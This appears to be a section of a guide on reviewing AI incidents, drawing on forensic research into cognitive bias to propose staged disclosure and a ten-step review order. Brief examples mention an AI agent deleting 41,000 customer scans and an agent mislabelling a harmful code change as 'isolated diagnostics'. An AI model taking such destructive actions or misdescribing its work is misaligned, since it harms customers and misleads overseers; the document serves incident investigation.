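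Words like "reportedly" correctly signal uncertainty, but they don't show which part of a claim is uncertain. Suppose the title for the invented example of the deleted scans were "AI agent reportedly panics and deletes customer scans". The logs prove the deletion and nothing supports the panic, but "reportedly" applies to both. A better title would be "AI agent deletes 41,000 customer scans during storage clean-up", with any claim about motive in the text beside its source.

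### Judging the evidence before hearing the theory

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when a detective tells them who the suspect is before they examine the evidence. In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The US Justice Department's inspector general later found that examiners had partly reasoned backwards, identifying features in the blurred print after seeing them in Mayfield's.

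Itiel Dror and two colleagues used that error in an experiment published in 2006. They gave each of five fingerprint experts a pair of prints that the expert had declared a match years earlier, and said that the pair came from the Mayfield case. Three now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one repeated the original conclusion. Five people are too few to estimate how often this happens, but the experiment shows that it can happen to experts.

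A larger study suggests how it happens. In 2015 Bradford Ulery and colleagues asked 170 fingerprint examiners to mark the features they saw in a fingerprint from a crime scene, and then compare it with one from a known person. In 90% of the matches they declared, the examiners had added or removed features after seeing the second print. Some of these changes were probably improvements, since a clear print can help people interpret a blurred one. In the study's one false match, though, the examiner had added almost all the matching features during the comparison.

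The study most similar to a review of AI logs comes from digital forensics. In 2021, Sunde and Dror gave 53 examiners the same computer file but different background information about the case. Those whose information suggested that the suspect was innocent found the fewest traces of evidence. Examiners given the same information also often disagreed with each other, so withholding it would not have made all their findings reliable.

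*Staged disclosure*, which forensic scientists call linear sequential unmasking, is meant to reduce the influence of framing. An examiner first studies only the crime-scene evidence and writes down what it shows and how certain they are. They then see the suspect's print or hear the theory of the case. They can change their conclusion at each stage, but they have to record the change and the reason. A colleague who already knows the case decides what the examiner sees and when.

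The evidence that background information affects experts is much stronger than the evidence that staged disclosure makes their final answers more accurate. Staged disclosure is still useful because information cannot influence a judgment that a reviewer wrote down before receiving it, and the written record lets others see exactly when the reviewer changed their mind.

In the invented deletion case, a reviewer would read the log up to 16:22 and assess the engineer's decision to grant access. They would then read about the lock and the deletion, and only afterwards learn that the folder held the only copies of the scans. They would read the company's explanation last.

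Famous incidents are harder to anonymise, since every qualified reviewer will have heard about the attack on Hugging Face. But a colleague could still remove the names and dates from a single episode. A reviewer could then judge whether the label "isolated diagnostics" on a harmful code change was deceptive, without knowing which agent wrote the change or why.

### An order of work for a review

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole. Some steps have experimental support, while others are based on investigators' experience of what works.

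| Step | Evidence for it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Save the logs, messages and software versions before questioning anyone, including the AI system. | Practice only, but later steps are impossible without it. | Storage, and a delay before repairs |
| 2. Write down the questions, including some about the organisation's own conduct, and list anything the review will exclude. | Practice only. METR's terms show how much the choice of questions can leave out. | A few hours, and possibly an argument with management |
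| 3. Appoint someone who knows the case to control what the reviewers see. | Indirect, from experiments on background information. | One person who cannot act as a reviewer |
| 4. Have the reviewers write a timeline from the record alone. | Good evidence that background information changes what experts find, but less that this step improves accuracy. | The slowest step when the record is long |
| 5. Have them judge each decision before they learn the outcome. | Strong evidence that outcomes affect judgments. Withholding the outcome prevents this. | Reviewers who have not heard the news |
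| 6. Show them the accounts one at a time and record every change of mind. | Indirect. It makes influence visible but may not prevent it. | More paperwork |
| 7. Write down one or two rival explanations, and rerun the incident where possible. | Experiments support considering alternatives. Reruns have overturned stated motives. | Access to the system, and sometimes a lot of computing |
| 8. Let the people and companies involved check the facts, and publish their comments. | Practice only, from the NTSB. | Time, and a risk of pressure on the reviewers |
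| 9. Publish the facts first, then the causes, with the uncertainty attached to each claim. | Practice only for the order of publication. | A longer wait for the conclusion |
| 10. Put corrections beside the original claim and say what happened instead, if anyone knows. | Good experimental evidence for supplying another cause. | Someone has to maintain the report |

The order matters most in the first six steps, because a reviewer who has read the company's explanation can no longer read the log without knowing that explanation. If reviewers learn the outcome too early, they should record when that happened and ask someone else to make the judgments in the fifth step.

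A small firm with one afternoon for a review could still save the logs, write its questions and ask an engineer from another team to draw up the timeline before reading anyone's explanation. It should spend any remaining time testing the most likely explanation. If it can't test that explanation, it should publish the timeline and say that the cause is unknown.
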